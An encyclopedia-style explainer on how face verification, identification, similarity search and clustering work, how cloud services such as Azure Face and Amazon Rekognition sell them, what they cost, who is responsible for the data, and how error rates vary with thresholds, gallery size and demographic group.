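# Face verification, clustering and similarity search: consent and surveillance

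## What do face verification, clustering and similarity search do?

Facial recognition software compares face images automatically, either to identify someone or to check whether two images show the same person. Phone owners use it to unlock their screens, banks to compare a customer's selfie with a passport photograph, photo apps to sort a family's pictures by person, and police forces to search millions of stored faces for a suspect. In each case, the software turns each face into a list of numbers called a *template* (vendors also say embedding, face vector or faceprint) and measures how close two templates are.

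Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) showed with *FaceNet*, a Google system, that verification, recognition and clustering can all use the distance between face templates. If a network makes good templates, verification only requires checking one distance, recognition requires finding the nearest stored templates, and clustering requires running an ordinary grouping algorithm. The parts have improved since, but the design has stayed much the same, as da Hora (2026) points out in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, a critical study of the technology.

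### From photograph to template

Suppose, for example, that a street camera captures a frame of a woman, Ana, walking past a shop. The frame holds about 2 million pixel values. A detector first draws a box around each face and marks five points on it: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. An alignment step rotates and scales the face until those points are in standard positions, and cuts out a square of 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network converts this square into 512 numbers, which are Ana's template.

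These sizes come from da Hora's account of a current system. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) used the same crop and the same 512 numbers for a training method that many systems still follow. Such a template takes up about 2 kilobytes in *City Sentinel* (2026), a surveillance system that matches faces on live camera feeds. At that size, templates for a million people take up about 2 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of an ordinary phone.

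The results depend heavily on the early steps, detection and alignment. If the detector misses a face, the system cannot process it further, and a badly aligned crop produces a different template. *CipherFace* (2025), a proposal for matching faces under encryption, cites an estimate that detection contributes up to 42% of a system's performance and alignment another 6%. These shares are rough because they depend on what replaces each step when it is removed.

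The numbers in a template are useful only when compared with those in another template from the same network. Schroff and colleagues had to devise a special training method to make templates from two different networks comparable. No single number in a template represents nose width or eye colour.

### How training puts one person's images close together

Comparing pixels directly would fail because the pixels of the same face change from one photograph to another. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, lists lighting, head pose, focus, resolution, glasses, hair, expression and make-up as causes. Two different people in the same sunglasses can look more alike than one person in two photographs. Training has to produce a network whose output depends on the differences between people and not on these changes.

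Schroff and colleagues did this with triplets of images. Each triplet has an anchor *a*, a second image *p* of the same person, and an image *n* of somebody else. Writing *f* for the network, they wanted every triplet to satisfy

$$\|f(a)-f(p)\|^2+\alpha<\|f(a)-f(n)\|^2$$

The squared distance from the anchor to the stranger must exceed the squared distance from the anchor to the same person's second image by at least a margin α, which the researchers set at 0.2. Whenever a triplet breaks this rule, the training program slightly adjusts the network's internal weights in the direction that would correct it. Most random triplets already satisfy the rule, because most strangers look very different, so they don't change the weights. The researchers therefore picked difficult triplets, in which the stranger lies almost as close to the anchor as the second image does. They trained the network on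 between 100 and 200 million face crops of about 8 million people.

*ArcFace* gives every person in the training set a centre, which is a direction in the space of templates. The network is trained to place each image at a smaller angle to its own person's centre than to anyone else's. Deng and colleagues made this harder by adding 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between an image and its correct centre before scoring the result. An image therefore has to be much closer to its own person's centre than to any other to score well. During training, the typical angle between an image and its centre shrank from around 90 degrees to around 30.

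After training, the developers discard the centres and keep only the part of the network that makes templates. That part works on people it has never processed, and Deng and colleagues tested it on such people by removing anyone who appeared in both the training and the test images. Adding a new person to a system therefore takes one usable photograph and no retraining.

### Four images and six scores

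The *similarity score* says how close two templates are. Many systems use the cosine of the angle between them:

$$S=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two templates number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths, so that only direction counts. A score of 1 means that both point the same way. (Some systems compute a distance instead, where lower means closer.)

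Two numbers per template are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a network has produced these four:

- P, Ana's passport photograph: (1, 0)
- Q, Ana's selfie: (0.96, 0.28)
- R, Ana on the street camera, half in shadow: (0.8, 0.6)
- S, a portrait of another woman, Bea: (0, 1)

All four have length 1, so the bottom line of the formula drops out. For Q and R the score is 0.96 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.94. The full set is:

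| | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| **Q** | | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| **R** | | | 0.60 |

The operator now needs a *threshold*, the score above which the system reports a match. Say 0.5.

**Verification** is a one-to-one comparison. Ana opens a bank account, hands over her passport and takes a selfie. The bank compares the selfie, Q, with P alone. Q is the *probe*, the image being examined. The score is 0.96, which counts as a match. If Bea tried to open an account with Ana's passport, comparing S with P would give a score of 0.

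**Identification** is one-to-many. An office building holds a *gallery*, a stored set of named templates, in which P belongs to Ana and S to Bea. The shadowy image R is the probe, and it scores 0.80 against Ana's template and 0.60 against Bea's. Both scores clear the threshold, so the system returns both candidates, with Ana first. At a threshold of 0.7, it would return only Ana. For a visitor who is not in the gallery, the correct result is an empty list.

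**Similarity search** ranks the faces in a collection by closeness to a given face, whether or not they are named. A search with Q returns P, R, S, in that order. A search with S returns R, Q, P, so the top result for Bea is a picture of Ana, because the collection has no other image of Bea. A search set to return a fixed number of faces will return them even if none shows the right person. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Vocabulary — Part 37* (2022), the international standard for biometric terms, allows a search to return either a fixed number of candidates or only those past a threshold.

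**Clustering** software compares the images in a collection with one another, without a probe image, and sorts them into groups that each seem to show one person. With a threshold of 0.5, this sorting produces errors.

### How two people end up in one group

The simplest way to cluster is to link every pair of images that clears the threshold, then group all the images connected by a chain of links. P, Q and R correctly link to one another. But R also links to S, at 0.60, so Bea is wrongly added to the group. Her portrait and Ana's passport photograph score 0 against each other, but they end up in the same group because each resembles R, the half-shadowed picture.

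Otto, Wang and Jain (2016), in *Clustering Millions of Faces by Identity*, used a procedure that ends in this kind of merging. They measured how many nearest neighbours two faces share instead of relying on raw distances between templates. This helps, but some groups still contained more than one person. When they clustered a standard set of 13,233 photographs, the group for the American politician Walter Mondale also contained images of three other people of similar demographics.

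Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the link between R and S and puts Bea in her own group, but raising it to 0.95 also removes R from Ana's group, splitting Ana into two people in the results. Nobody can look up the right setting, because nobody knows how many people appear in a collection of unlabelled photographs. Otto and colleagues tried several settings and reported the best result, but they could identify it only because part of their collection had labels, which an investigator with a seized hard drive doesn't have.

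Other designs try to prevent chaining directly. *Linkage Based Face Clustering via Graph Convolution Network* (2019) adopts a method that raises the threshold step by step, but only inside suspiciously large groups. Apple says that the version of Photos released with iOS 15 in 2021 takes the median distance between the members of two groups before merging them. In the example, S scores 0, 0.28 and 0.60 against Ana's three images, so Bea stays out of Ana's group because the median, 0.28, is well below 0.5.

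### The threshold is somebody's choice

*City Sentinel* reports a match above a cosine score of 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a crowd-monitoring system that looks for missing people at mass gatherings, also uses *ArcFace* templates of 512 numbers and the same formula, but its threshold is 0.72. A pair of faces that scores 0.5 would count as a match in *City Sentinel* but not in *Drishti*. The two thresholds are not strictly comparable, because networks trained on different data spread their scores differently. In both cases the developers chose the threshold by trial, using 200 test pairs for *Drishti*.

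AWS lets its customers set the minimum similarity score, from 0 to 100, for a match. The default is 80, according to *Comparing faces in images*, an AWS guide for programmers. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* recommends 99 where accurate matches are important, as in police work, and accepts 80 for a personal photo collection, where a few wrong pictures do little harm. A higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed ones.

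A face-matching score is not a probability, though it can look like one when the scale ends at 1 or 100. Microsoft says that a score of 0.9 from its service does not mean a 90% chance that the two faces match. AWS is less careful, calling its score "a statistical measure of how likely" two faces are the same person, although it adds that even a score of 99% does not guarantee a match.

The similarity score depends only on the two images, but the chance that they show the same person also depends on how many other people could have produced that score. A score of 0.60 between a selfie and the passport its owner has just handed over may be decent evidence of a match. The same score at the top of a search through ten million faces may be very weak evidence, because among that many strangers some will score 0.60 by chance.

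Da Hora argues that the problem starts earlier, with the decision to treat numerical similarity between faces as identity. People recognise each other through memory and context, and the process discards both as soon as it crops the image. Da Hora concludes that better accuracy cannot fix the harm and that institutions should stop using the method. Da Hora accurately describes what is lost, but whether that justifies abolition probably depends on the use, such as a phone that falls back on a passcode or a welfare office that treats the score as final.

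### What the operator needs beforehand

| Function | What must exist first | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A claimed identity and one template to compare with | A score, and match or no match |
| Identification | A gallery with an identity for each template | A list of candidates, possibly empty |
| Similarity search | One face and any collection of faces | Faces ranked by closeness |
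| Clustering | A pile of faces | Unnamed groups |

Microsoft's *Data and privacy for Face* describes the same distinction in the inputs to each function. Identification can compare a face against stored "persons", each with several templates. Similarity search takes a plain list of faces, and grouping takes only the random identifiers that the service assigns when it detects a face.

In verification, the person is normally present and aware of the check, because she has claimed an identity and is looking into a camera. Identification does not require her presence or knowledge. Somebody must first link names to templates. Employees at an office door may well do this themselves, but an operator can also load photographs it already holds. A passer-by whose face becomes the probe does not have to do anything.

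Similarity search and clustering also work without names. They need only photographs in which a detector can find a face, and because the network needs no retraining for new people, it doesn't matter who took them. Otto and colleagues sorted 123 million images collected by a web crawler into more than 10 million groups, without knowing how many people the images showed. The people in them did not have to enrol, pose or answer questions.

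The researchers had serious uses in mind, such as helping investigators go through the tens of thousands of images and videos collected after the Boston Marathon bombing, and identifying victims in child abuse material. In such cases nobody can ask the people shown for consent. Because the method works without consent, anyone else with a large collection of pictures can use it too.

### Detection and guesses about age or mood

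Two other kinds of face software often come in the same package. *Face detection* determines whether an image contains a face and where it is. Microsoft's detector returns the coordinates of a box around the face and creates no template, so it cannot tell one person from another. Customers whom Microsoft has approved can change one setting so that the same request also produces a template, which expires within 24 hours.

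Face detection has its own confidence score, which is easy to confuse with similarity. In AWS's results, "confidence" is the likelihood that the box contains a face, while "similarity" compares that face with another. One of AWS's own sample programs, for the second version of its Java toolkit, mixes them up by printing the detection confidence after the words "matches with". A programmer who copied it would report a near-certain match for almost any clear picture of a face.

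*Facial analysis* estimates attributes such as age range or mood. Verification, identification, search and clustering do not depend on these estimates. The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies estimates of age and gender as "biometric properties", which are descriptions of a person derived from an image. Thousands of people share the description "woman, 30 to 40, smiling", so it does not identify anyone by itself. AWS advertises that its software can analyse mood and age range. Microsoft has withdrawn its emotion, gender and age classifiers from general use, citing the risk of stereotyping and discrimination, but keeps them for a few accessibility tools.

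### How one name identifies a whole group

Clustering the four images at 0.7 produces two unnamed groups, one with P, Q and R and one with S. If somebody types "Ana" under the passport photograph, the other two images in its group, the selfie and the street-camera frame, immediately get her name too, although nobody has looked at either of them. The frame used to show an unknown woman walking past a shop, and now it is a record of where Ana was.

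Photo apps offer this as a convenience. Google's *Set up and manage your face groups*, a help page for Google Photos, explains that users can add a name or nickname at the top of a group and then search the library for it. The name can also apply to photos in which no face is visible, because Google may group photos taken close together in time in which a person wears the same clothes. It also applies to photos grouped by mistake. If the software had clustered at 0.5, Bea's portrait would now be labelled "Ana" too.

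Once a group is named, it also works as a gallery. Apple's software compares each new picture with the groups it has already built and either assigns the face to a known person or marks it as unknown. Clustering plus a single name therefore makes it possible to identify someone without that person doing anything. Apple runs the process on the user's own device and Google keeps labels private to each account, but these are product decisions that other operators need not copy.

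The name can come from any source, such as a tag on a social network, a caption, or an identity photograph that someone compares with the collection. The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines "unidentified biometric data" as data whose subject is "currently unknown". Even where an operator has deliberately cut the link to a person's details, the data "ultimately remains attributable to an individual", according to the standard.

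## How are these functions sold as cloud services?

A company can match faces without training a network or buying special computers. It can open an account with a cloud provider and have its own program send photographs to the provider's computers, which return the results. The provider publishes a list of the requests a program can send, called an application programming interface (API), and charges a fraction of a cent for most requests. Microsoft sells a service like this called Azure Face, and AWS sells one called Amazon Rekognition.

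AWS supplies no ready-made galleries of faces, so every customer builds its own. The closest thing to an exception is celebrity recognition, for which AWS trained a model to name well-known people in politics, sport, business and entertainment. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, a celebrity who objects can email customer support to be removed.

### What a customer can request

| Function | Azure Face | Amazon Rekognition |
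|---|---|---|
| Verification | Verify | CompareFaces |
| Identification | Identify | SearchUsers, SearchUsersByImage |
| Similarity search | Find Similar | SearchFaces, SearchFacesByImage |
| Clustering | Group | No single operation |
| Storing faces for later searches | Person groups and face lists | IndexFaces, which fills a "face collection" |
| Liveness check | Detect Liveness | Face Liveness |

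A *liveness check* tests whether a real person is in front of the camera rather than a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask.

Find Similar, part of Microsoft's Azure Face service, has two modes, matchPerson and matchFace. *What is the Azure Face service?* gives an example with five candidate pictures, two of which show the woman in the search picture. If a customer asks for four results, matchPerson returns only those two, because it drops any candidate that fails a verification check. The matchFace mode returns four pictures, including two of other people.

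Microsoft's Group function puts faces that resemble no others in a list called "messyGroup". Microsoft warns that one person may end up in several clusters, for example because their facial expressions differ. Rekognition customers must cluster faces themselves by running searches and recording the results. In *Rekognition Face to UserId association limit*, a thread on AWS's help forum, a customer with between 100,000 and a million family photographs complains that the service accepts only 100 faces per person. The advice in the thread was to track the groups in a separate database.

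### A bank compares a selfie with an identity card

Suppose Ana opens a bank account from home, and the bank's app photographs her face and then her identity card. If the bank uses Rekognition, its program sends both pictures in a single CompareFaces request. According to AWS's reference page *CompareFaces*, the service compares the largest face in the first picture with up to 100 faces in the second. It returns a similarity score and the face's position for each match. The bank chooses the similarity threshold, and its own program decides whether Ana gets her account. AWS recommends that a human review the result first if it affects somebody's access to services.

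AWS calls this a *stateless* operation. After sending the answer, it keeps neither the templates nor the score.

It is less clear what happens to the two pictures, because AWS's statements are hard to reconcile. Its *Understanding non-storage and storage API operations* tells programmers that no Rekognition operation retains the images it receives, but its FAQs say that AWS may store images to run the service and, unless the customer opts out, to improve Rekognition and its other AI products. A cautious bank can set an opt-out policy for its account and ask AWS Support to delete any images already stored.

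Azure splits the same job into three requests. The bank sends each picture in its own Detect request. Microsoft stores the template and returns a random identifier for it, called a *face ID*. The bank then sends the two IDs in a Verify request and learns whether the faces match. Microsoft does not keep the photographs after analysis or use them for training. The templates expire after 24 hours, but the bank can shorten this to as little as 60 seconds.

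The bank has a good reason to shorten the face ID's lifetime, because the same ID also works in Identify, Find Similar and Group requests. Until it expires, someone at the bank could search a gallery for Ana without taking another picture of her.

A thief could hold a photograph of Ana up to the camera, so the bank will probably want a liveness check too. Azure deletes the data from a liveness session after 48 hours, or earlier if the bank asks. Up to version 1.2 of the service, a liveness check on its own created no template. Since the preview of version 1.3, Microsoft has stored one for up to 48 hours unless the customer turns off abuse monitoring. With these settings, Ana's template from the liveness check can last twice as long as the one from the comparison.

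None of this limits what the bank stores on its own computers. A stateless request to AWS leaves no template at AWS, but the bank may still have the selfie and the picture of the card.

### A venue stores faces and searches them later

Suppose a concert hall wants to recognise its members at the door. On Rekognition, it first creates a *face collection*, a gallery tied to its account and to one of AWS's geographical regions. It then sends each member's photograph in an IndexFaces request. AWS extracts a template, stores it in the collection without the photograph, and returns a face ID, which the hall can record next to the member's name in its own database.

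When a member arrives, a camera takes a picture and the hall's program sends it in a SearchFacesByImage request. The hall gets a list of stored faces with similarity scores above its chosen threshold, closest match first. For a similar system at an office entrance, AWS suggests requiring a score of about 99 before the door opens.

IndexFaces can store more people than the hall intended. It detects the faces in a picture and adds each one to the collection with its own ID, according to AWS's *Managing face collections, faces, and users*. If Ana sends a holiday photograph as her membership picture and Bea is standing behind her, the hall may enrol Bea as well. The hall could avoid this by cropping the picture first.

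The templates stay in the collection until the hall deletes them. The hall can remove single faces with DeleteFaces or the whole collection with DeleteCollection. If it has combined several pictures of Ana into one "user" to improve accuracy, it must detach each face from that user before deleting the face, or delete the user too. Ana has no AWS account, so she has to ask the hall to do this.

Azure makes the change from temporary to persistent storage more visible. The hall creates a person group, adds a "person" for each member, and attaches detected faces to that person. Microsoft's training page *Verify and identify faces* explains that the IDs of these faces no longer expire after 24 hours, which is why Microsoft calls them *persisted* faces. Deleting a "person" also deletes that person's templates. If the hall stops being a customer, Microsoft's suggested wording for customers' privacy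 notices allows "a limited grace period" before the data must be deleted.

Microsoft also lets the hall give a program permission to search but not to add or delete faces. This is a sensible setting for the software behind a door camera, since an intruder who took control of the software could run searches but could not enrol anybody.

The hall might later use the collection for something else. If there is a fight in the bar, a security guard can search the members' faces using a frame from the bar's camera. The guard's program sends the same kind of request as the one at the door, at the same price. A member who agreed to quick entry may never have expected this, but neither service requires her to do anything more.

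AWS never gives customers the templates. Templates from different networks are not comparable, so a hall that changes providers has to process the original photographs again. This probably gives many customers a reason to keep the photographs, even though they are no longer needed for matching.

### What a million searches cost

"Searching one million images" can mean looking for one face among a million stored faces or searching a gallery with each of a million new pictures. The two jobs have very different prices.

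Rekognition charges per image it analyses, not per comparison. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists the first million face requests each month at $0.001 each and the next four million at $0.0008. One search among a million stored faces therefore costs a tenth of a cent, and a million searches cost $1,000.

Azure charges per transaction, and each identification takes two. In reply to Sharma's (2026) help forum question about an employee attendance system, *FACE Recognization with geocoding*, a Microsoft moderator confirmed that each clock-in would count as one Detect and one Identify transaction. *Azure Face API*, a listing on the software review site TrustRadius, gives the price as $1 per 1,000 transactions for the first million and $0.80 per 1,000 from there to five million. A million identifications would therefore cost $1,800, with $1,000 for the first million transactions and $800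 for the second.

The table below treats each job as the only one in its month, with one face in every picture.

| Job | Amazon Rekognition | Azure Face |
|---|---|---|
| Enrol a million people | $1,000 | $1,800 |
| Store their templates for a month | $10 | $10 |
| Search them for one face | $0.001 | $0.002 |
| Search them with a million pictures | $1,000 | $1,800 |
| Run a million liveness checks | $13,750 | about $15,000 |

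The Azure enrolment figure assumes one request to create each person and another to add a face, and excludes a small charge for training the group. The Azure storage price comes from another software directory, SpotSaaS's *Azure Face API In-depth Pricing Details*. Microsoft says in *Face API pricing* that its prices are estimates that vary with the customer's agreement, so a large buyer may well pay less.

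Storing faces has become almost free, but the price of searching them has hardly changed. In 2016 Microsoft charged 50 cents a month for every 1,000 stored faces, and the directory now lists 1 cent. AWS already charged $0.001 for each of the first million images before the price cut it announced in *Amazon Rekognition reduces pricing of all Image APIs by up to 38%* (2021). Its four rates for face matching are the same now as before the cut, although customers now reach the cheaper ones after fewer images.

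Small customers pay little. The moderator who answered Sharma counted 44,000 transactions a month for 500 employees who clock in and out on 22 days. At the listed price, those transactions cost $44. Adding a liveness check to every clock-in would cost about $330 more. An office of 100 people would need 8,800 transactions, which is within Azure's free allowance of 30,000 a month.

Pictures of crowds cost more to search, because SearchFacesByImage uses only the largest face in each picture. AWS's *SearchFacesByImage* describes two ways to search for the other faces. The customer can detect all the faces, cut each one out and search with the cut-outs, or it can add the whole picture to a collection with IndexFaces and search with the resulting IDs. For a million street pictures with five faces each, the cut-out method would cost $5,200, made up of $1,000 for detection and $4,200 for five million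 searches. The indexing method would cost $4,800, plus $50 to store the five million templates for a month. The method that adds every passer-by to a stored collection is therefore about $350 cheaper.

Rate limits do little to hinder large-scale identification. Microsoft's *Azure Face service quotas and limits* lists a standard allowance of 10 requests a second. At that rate, a million identifications would take a little over two days. A customer that spreads the work over several Azure resources in one region can reach 200 requests a second and finish in under three hours.

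### How large a gallery can be

A Rekognition collection can hold 20 million face templates, according to AWS documentation quoted by the forum customer with the family photographs. Storing that many costs $200 a month at the listed price.

Azure's large person groups hold up to a million people each, with up to 248 faces per person. A customer can create a million such groups, up to a total of a billion people. In 2021 Microsoft introduced a preview of PersonDirectory, a single structure that holds 75 million people, more than the population of the United Kingdom. Storing 75 million templates, one per person, would cost about $750 a month. Neither price nor capacity would stop an organisation that had the photographs from building a gallery of a whole country.

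### Who answers for the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides responsibility between a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the examples above, the bank and the concert hall are controllers. Microsoft classifies Azure Face as a processor in every region where it sells the service, and it offers customers a ready-made notice that Microsoft stores and processes templates "only as instructed by" them.

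The contracts follow the same division, including outside Europe. Microsoft makes its customers responsible for telling people about the processing, obtaining their consent and deleting the data, where the law requires this. AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms* (2024) are more detailed, and cover the GDPR as well as American laws such as the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. The customer must obtain any necessary consent on behalf of AWS as well as itself, instruct AWS to delete data when the law requires it, and show proof of consent if AWS asks. If somebody sues AWS because the customer failed in these duties, the customer must cover AWS's costs.

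This arrangement makes some practical sense because the bank deals with Ana, at least through her phone, and can ask for her consent, whereas AWS has no contact with her. But the terms allow AWS to request proof of consent without requiring it to check, so a customer that never asked anyone for consent could run searches until somebody complained.

AWS uses customers' images to improve its own products, which fits the processor role badly. A company that uses data for its own purposes looks more like a controller for that part of the work. AWS says it will use content only "with your consent", but "your" refers to the customer, not the person in the photograph. AWS also publishes sample wording that customers can use to ask people for consent. It covers the use of biometric data "for the purpose of providing the service" and does not mention improving AWS's models. A bank that copied the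 sample and forgot to opt out might therefore let AWS use Ana's pictures in a way she had never agreed to. Microsoft avoids this problem by not training on customers' images.

### What the provider doesn't know

A CompareFaces request has only four fields: two images, a threshold and a setting for image quality. It has no field for anyone's name, the reason for the comparison or evidence of consent. AWS would see no difference between the concert hall's search for a member at the door and a stalker's search for a former partner.

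The provider knows which account sent the request, how many requests that account makes and how large its collections are. Some customers also store names with the faces, as PersonDirectory allows. AWS lets authorised employees see content that Rekognition processes, so it could in principle inspect pictures. But a picture of a woman in a doorway would not show an employee why someone was looking for her. AWS asks anyone who suspects abuse of Rekognition to report it, and says it will investigate.

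Microsoft learns more in advance because customers must describe their intended use when they apply for access. But since 2023, Microsoft has let approved software companies pass access on to their own clients, who don't have to go through formal approval. If the concert hall bought its entry system from such a company, Microsoft would have approved the company but not the hall.

Ana can't learn what happens to her template by reading AWS's privacy notice, because under the AWS customer agreement the notice doesn't apply to content that customers upload. If a government orders AWS to hand over a customer's content, AWS promises to tell the customer unless the law forbids it, so Ana would learn of the order only if the concert hall told her.

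## How often are the matches wrong, and for whom?

A face-matching system can make two kinds of mistake. A *false match* occurs when images of two different people score at or above the threshold, for example when Bea tries to open a bank account with Ana's passport and the software accepts her. A *false non-match* occurs when two images of the same person score below the threshold, for example when the software rejects Ana because her passport photograph is nine years old. The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that produce a match. The *false non-match rate* is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that fail to produce one.

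Searches have their own error rates, because each search compares one face with a whole gallery. The *false positive identification rate* is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that return someone. The *miss rate* is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that don't return them. These definitions follow *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a guide to the tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs on developers' face-matching software.

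### What moving the threshold does

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows how false matches and misses trade off in the Cognitec software that British police use to search their national database of custody photographs. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, searched about 180,000 custody images for 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. It ran the searches first with a reference picture of each volunteer included among the images, and then without.

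| Threshold | Somebody returned although the person was absent | Right person found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 finds seven more people in every hundred and adds a few false positives. A further drop to 0.70 finds less than one more per hundred, while false positives rise twelvefold.

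The best setting depends partly on how many of the faces belong to people the system is supposed to match. NIST contrasts a pharmacy that checks its pharmacists' identity before they dispense drugs with a stadium that checks its visitors against a watchlist. Almost everyone who uses the pharmacy's system is who they claim to be, so the software has few chances to make a false match. Hardly any of the stadium's visitors are on the watchlist, so the software could falsely match almost any of them, and these errors harm bystanders.

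Some police searches use no threshold. According to NIST, police have historically set their systems to return a fixed number of the closest faces, however low they score. The false positive identification rate of such a search is 100%, so the person who reviews the list has to rule out the wrong matches.

### One search through a million faces

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern systems can have a false match rate below one in a million while missing fewer than 1% of true pairs, on images like those that governments use. At a bank counter, software with a false match rate of one in a million would accept about one in every million impostors.

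Now use it to search for a stranger in a gallery of a million people. The search makes a million comparisons, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, so it can expect one false match. To return nobody, it has to get all million comparisons right. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

$$1-(1-\text{FMR})^N=1-(1-0.000001)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.63$$

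where FMR is the false match rate and *N* is the size of the gallery. The search therefore has about a 63% chance of returning at least one wrong person. (The average is still one, because some searches return two or three.)

With ten million people in the gallery, a search would return ten false matches on average, and almost always at least one. NIST's largest tests use a gallery of 12 million. To limit false positives to one search in a thousand at that size, software that follows this formula would need a false match rate of about one in 12 billion. The usual remedy is to raise the threshold as the gallery grows, which increases the number of misses.

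The formula doesn't fit every product. Some developers adjust each score based on the other scores in the same search. Others index the templates and compare the probe with only some of them. NIST has found algorithms whose false positive identification rate stays roughly constant as the gallery grows, and it advises testing searches directly instead of predicting their results from one-to-one tests. The formula also assumes that everybody has the same false match rate, but rates differ greatly between people.

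### A camera in a busy street

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a police camera in a day, and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of the people on the list and raises a false alert for 0.01% of everyone else. It produces 18 true alerts and about ten false ones, and misses two people on the list.

The software correctly raised no alert for 99.99% of the bystanders, yet 10 of its 28 alerts, more than a third, were wrong. If only two wanted people had walked past, it would have raised about two true alerts and still about ten false ones. A test of the software can't predict the share of alerts that will be wrong, because that share depends on who is in the street.

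These figures are close to those in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The test used videos from 2022 of volunteers walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognised 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. With 18,000 faces on the list, the laboratory expects one false alert per 5,700 people. In the imaginary street, that would mean about 18 true alerts and 18 false ones. A list of 1,800 faces would produce only about two false alerts, but it might also include fewer of the 20 wanted people.

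The false alert rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only seven false alerts in almost 4,000 walks past the camera, and three people set off all seven. The laboratory measured the rate with a watchlist of 180,000 and scaled it down. The detection rate also varied by day and place, from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% in Piccadilly Circus.

### Twenty-eight members of Congress

The best-known argument about thresholds began in July 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, tested Amazon Rekognition. The ACLU compared photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs, at a cost of $12.33. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. Eleven of the 28 (39%) were people of colour, who made up about a fifth of Congress.

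The ACLU had left the threshold at its default of 80. An Amazon spokesperson replied within days that 80 was acceptable for recognising objects such as hot dogs and chairs, but that police should use at least 95. Matt Wood, a manager at AWS, recommended 99 for police work in a blog post. Amazon repeated the test on a collection of more than 850,000 faces that academic researchers often use, and reported no misidentifications at 99. Wood also complained that the ACLU had not published its data or methods in detail.

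Amazon was right that a higher threshold removes most errors of this kind. But its test used a different gallery, and finding no false matches doesn't show how many true matches the software would miss at a threshold of 99. Amazon also chose the default threshold, and a police force that opens an account today and doesn't change it still gets a setting that the company considers unsuitable for police.

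The ACLU's result also shows how a tiny error rate per comparison can become a large error rate per person when the gallery is large. The test involved about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 errors amount to a false match rate of roughly two in a million. Yet the software matched one in 19 members of Congress with a stranger's arrest photograph.

### What *Gender Shades* tested

Five months before the ACLU's test, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested how well three commercial programs classify faces as male or female. On photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, the programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. People often cite the paper as evidence that face matching fails on dark-skinned women, but its figures are not false match rates, because none of the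 programs compared one face with another.

NIST complains about this confusion between face "analysis" and recognition in its guide. The study still prompted NIST to begin assessing demographic differences in face matching in 2019, according to *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update. NIST tested one-to-one and one-to-many algorithms by sex, age, and race or country of birth. It found higher false match rates among women, East Asian and African people, the old and the very young, with exceptions for some algorithms, including several from Asia.

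### NIST's current results

NIST's guide, which it updated in December 2025, still shows those patterns. It gives the following false match rates for one algorithm. Each comparison is between two people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, and the threshold is the same for everyone.

| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
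| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

The nominal false match rate at this threshold was 1 in 33,000, but the rate for elderly Nigerian women was more than 400 times that.

NIST also ran searches in a gallery of border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people. With one algorithm, 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women who were not in the gallery returned another East Asian woman. For East European men, the equivalent rate was about 1 in 1,300. Part of this gap arose because the gallery held about 94,000 East Asian women and only 17,000 East European men, so the women had more potential lookalikes. False positives between different groups were generally at least ten times rarer than those within a group. A person's risk of a false match therefore depends partly on how many people of the same sex and origin the operator has enrolled.

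The gap in false match rates between demographic groups depends heavily on the algorithm. NIST estimates that West African women had about four times the false match rate of East European women with one algorithm, and about 60 times with another.

In these tests, NIST groups people by country of birth, not skin colour, because that is what its records contain. The high rates among East Asian women suggest that dark skin is not the main explanation for false matches. NIST blames developers who train on too narrow a range of faces and don't train their networks to equalise the rates. Skin colour probably matters more for misses because, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains, a badly adjusted camera can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin. But the differences between groups are much larger for false matches than for misses.

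Critics have objected that NIST's photographs are better than those from real deployments. NIST agrees that poor photographs increase misses, but answers that the large differences it found in false matches between groups appear even in good frontal portraits. It has not yet established how poor photographs affect those differences, which may grow or shrink depending on the algorithm.

An operator can reduce the harm by setting the threshold for the group with the most false positives. It can't easily set a separate threshold for each group, because the system usually can't adjust to the person in the picture. The stricter threshold therefore applies to everyone, and the system misses more true matches in every group.

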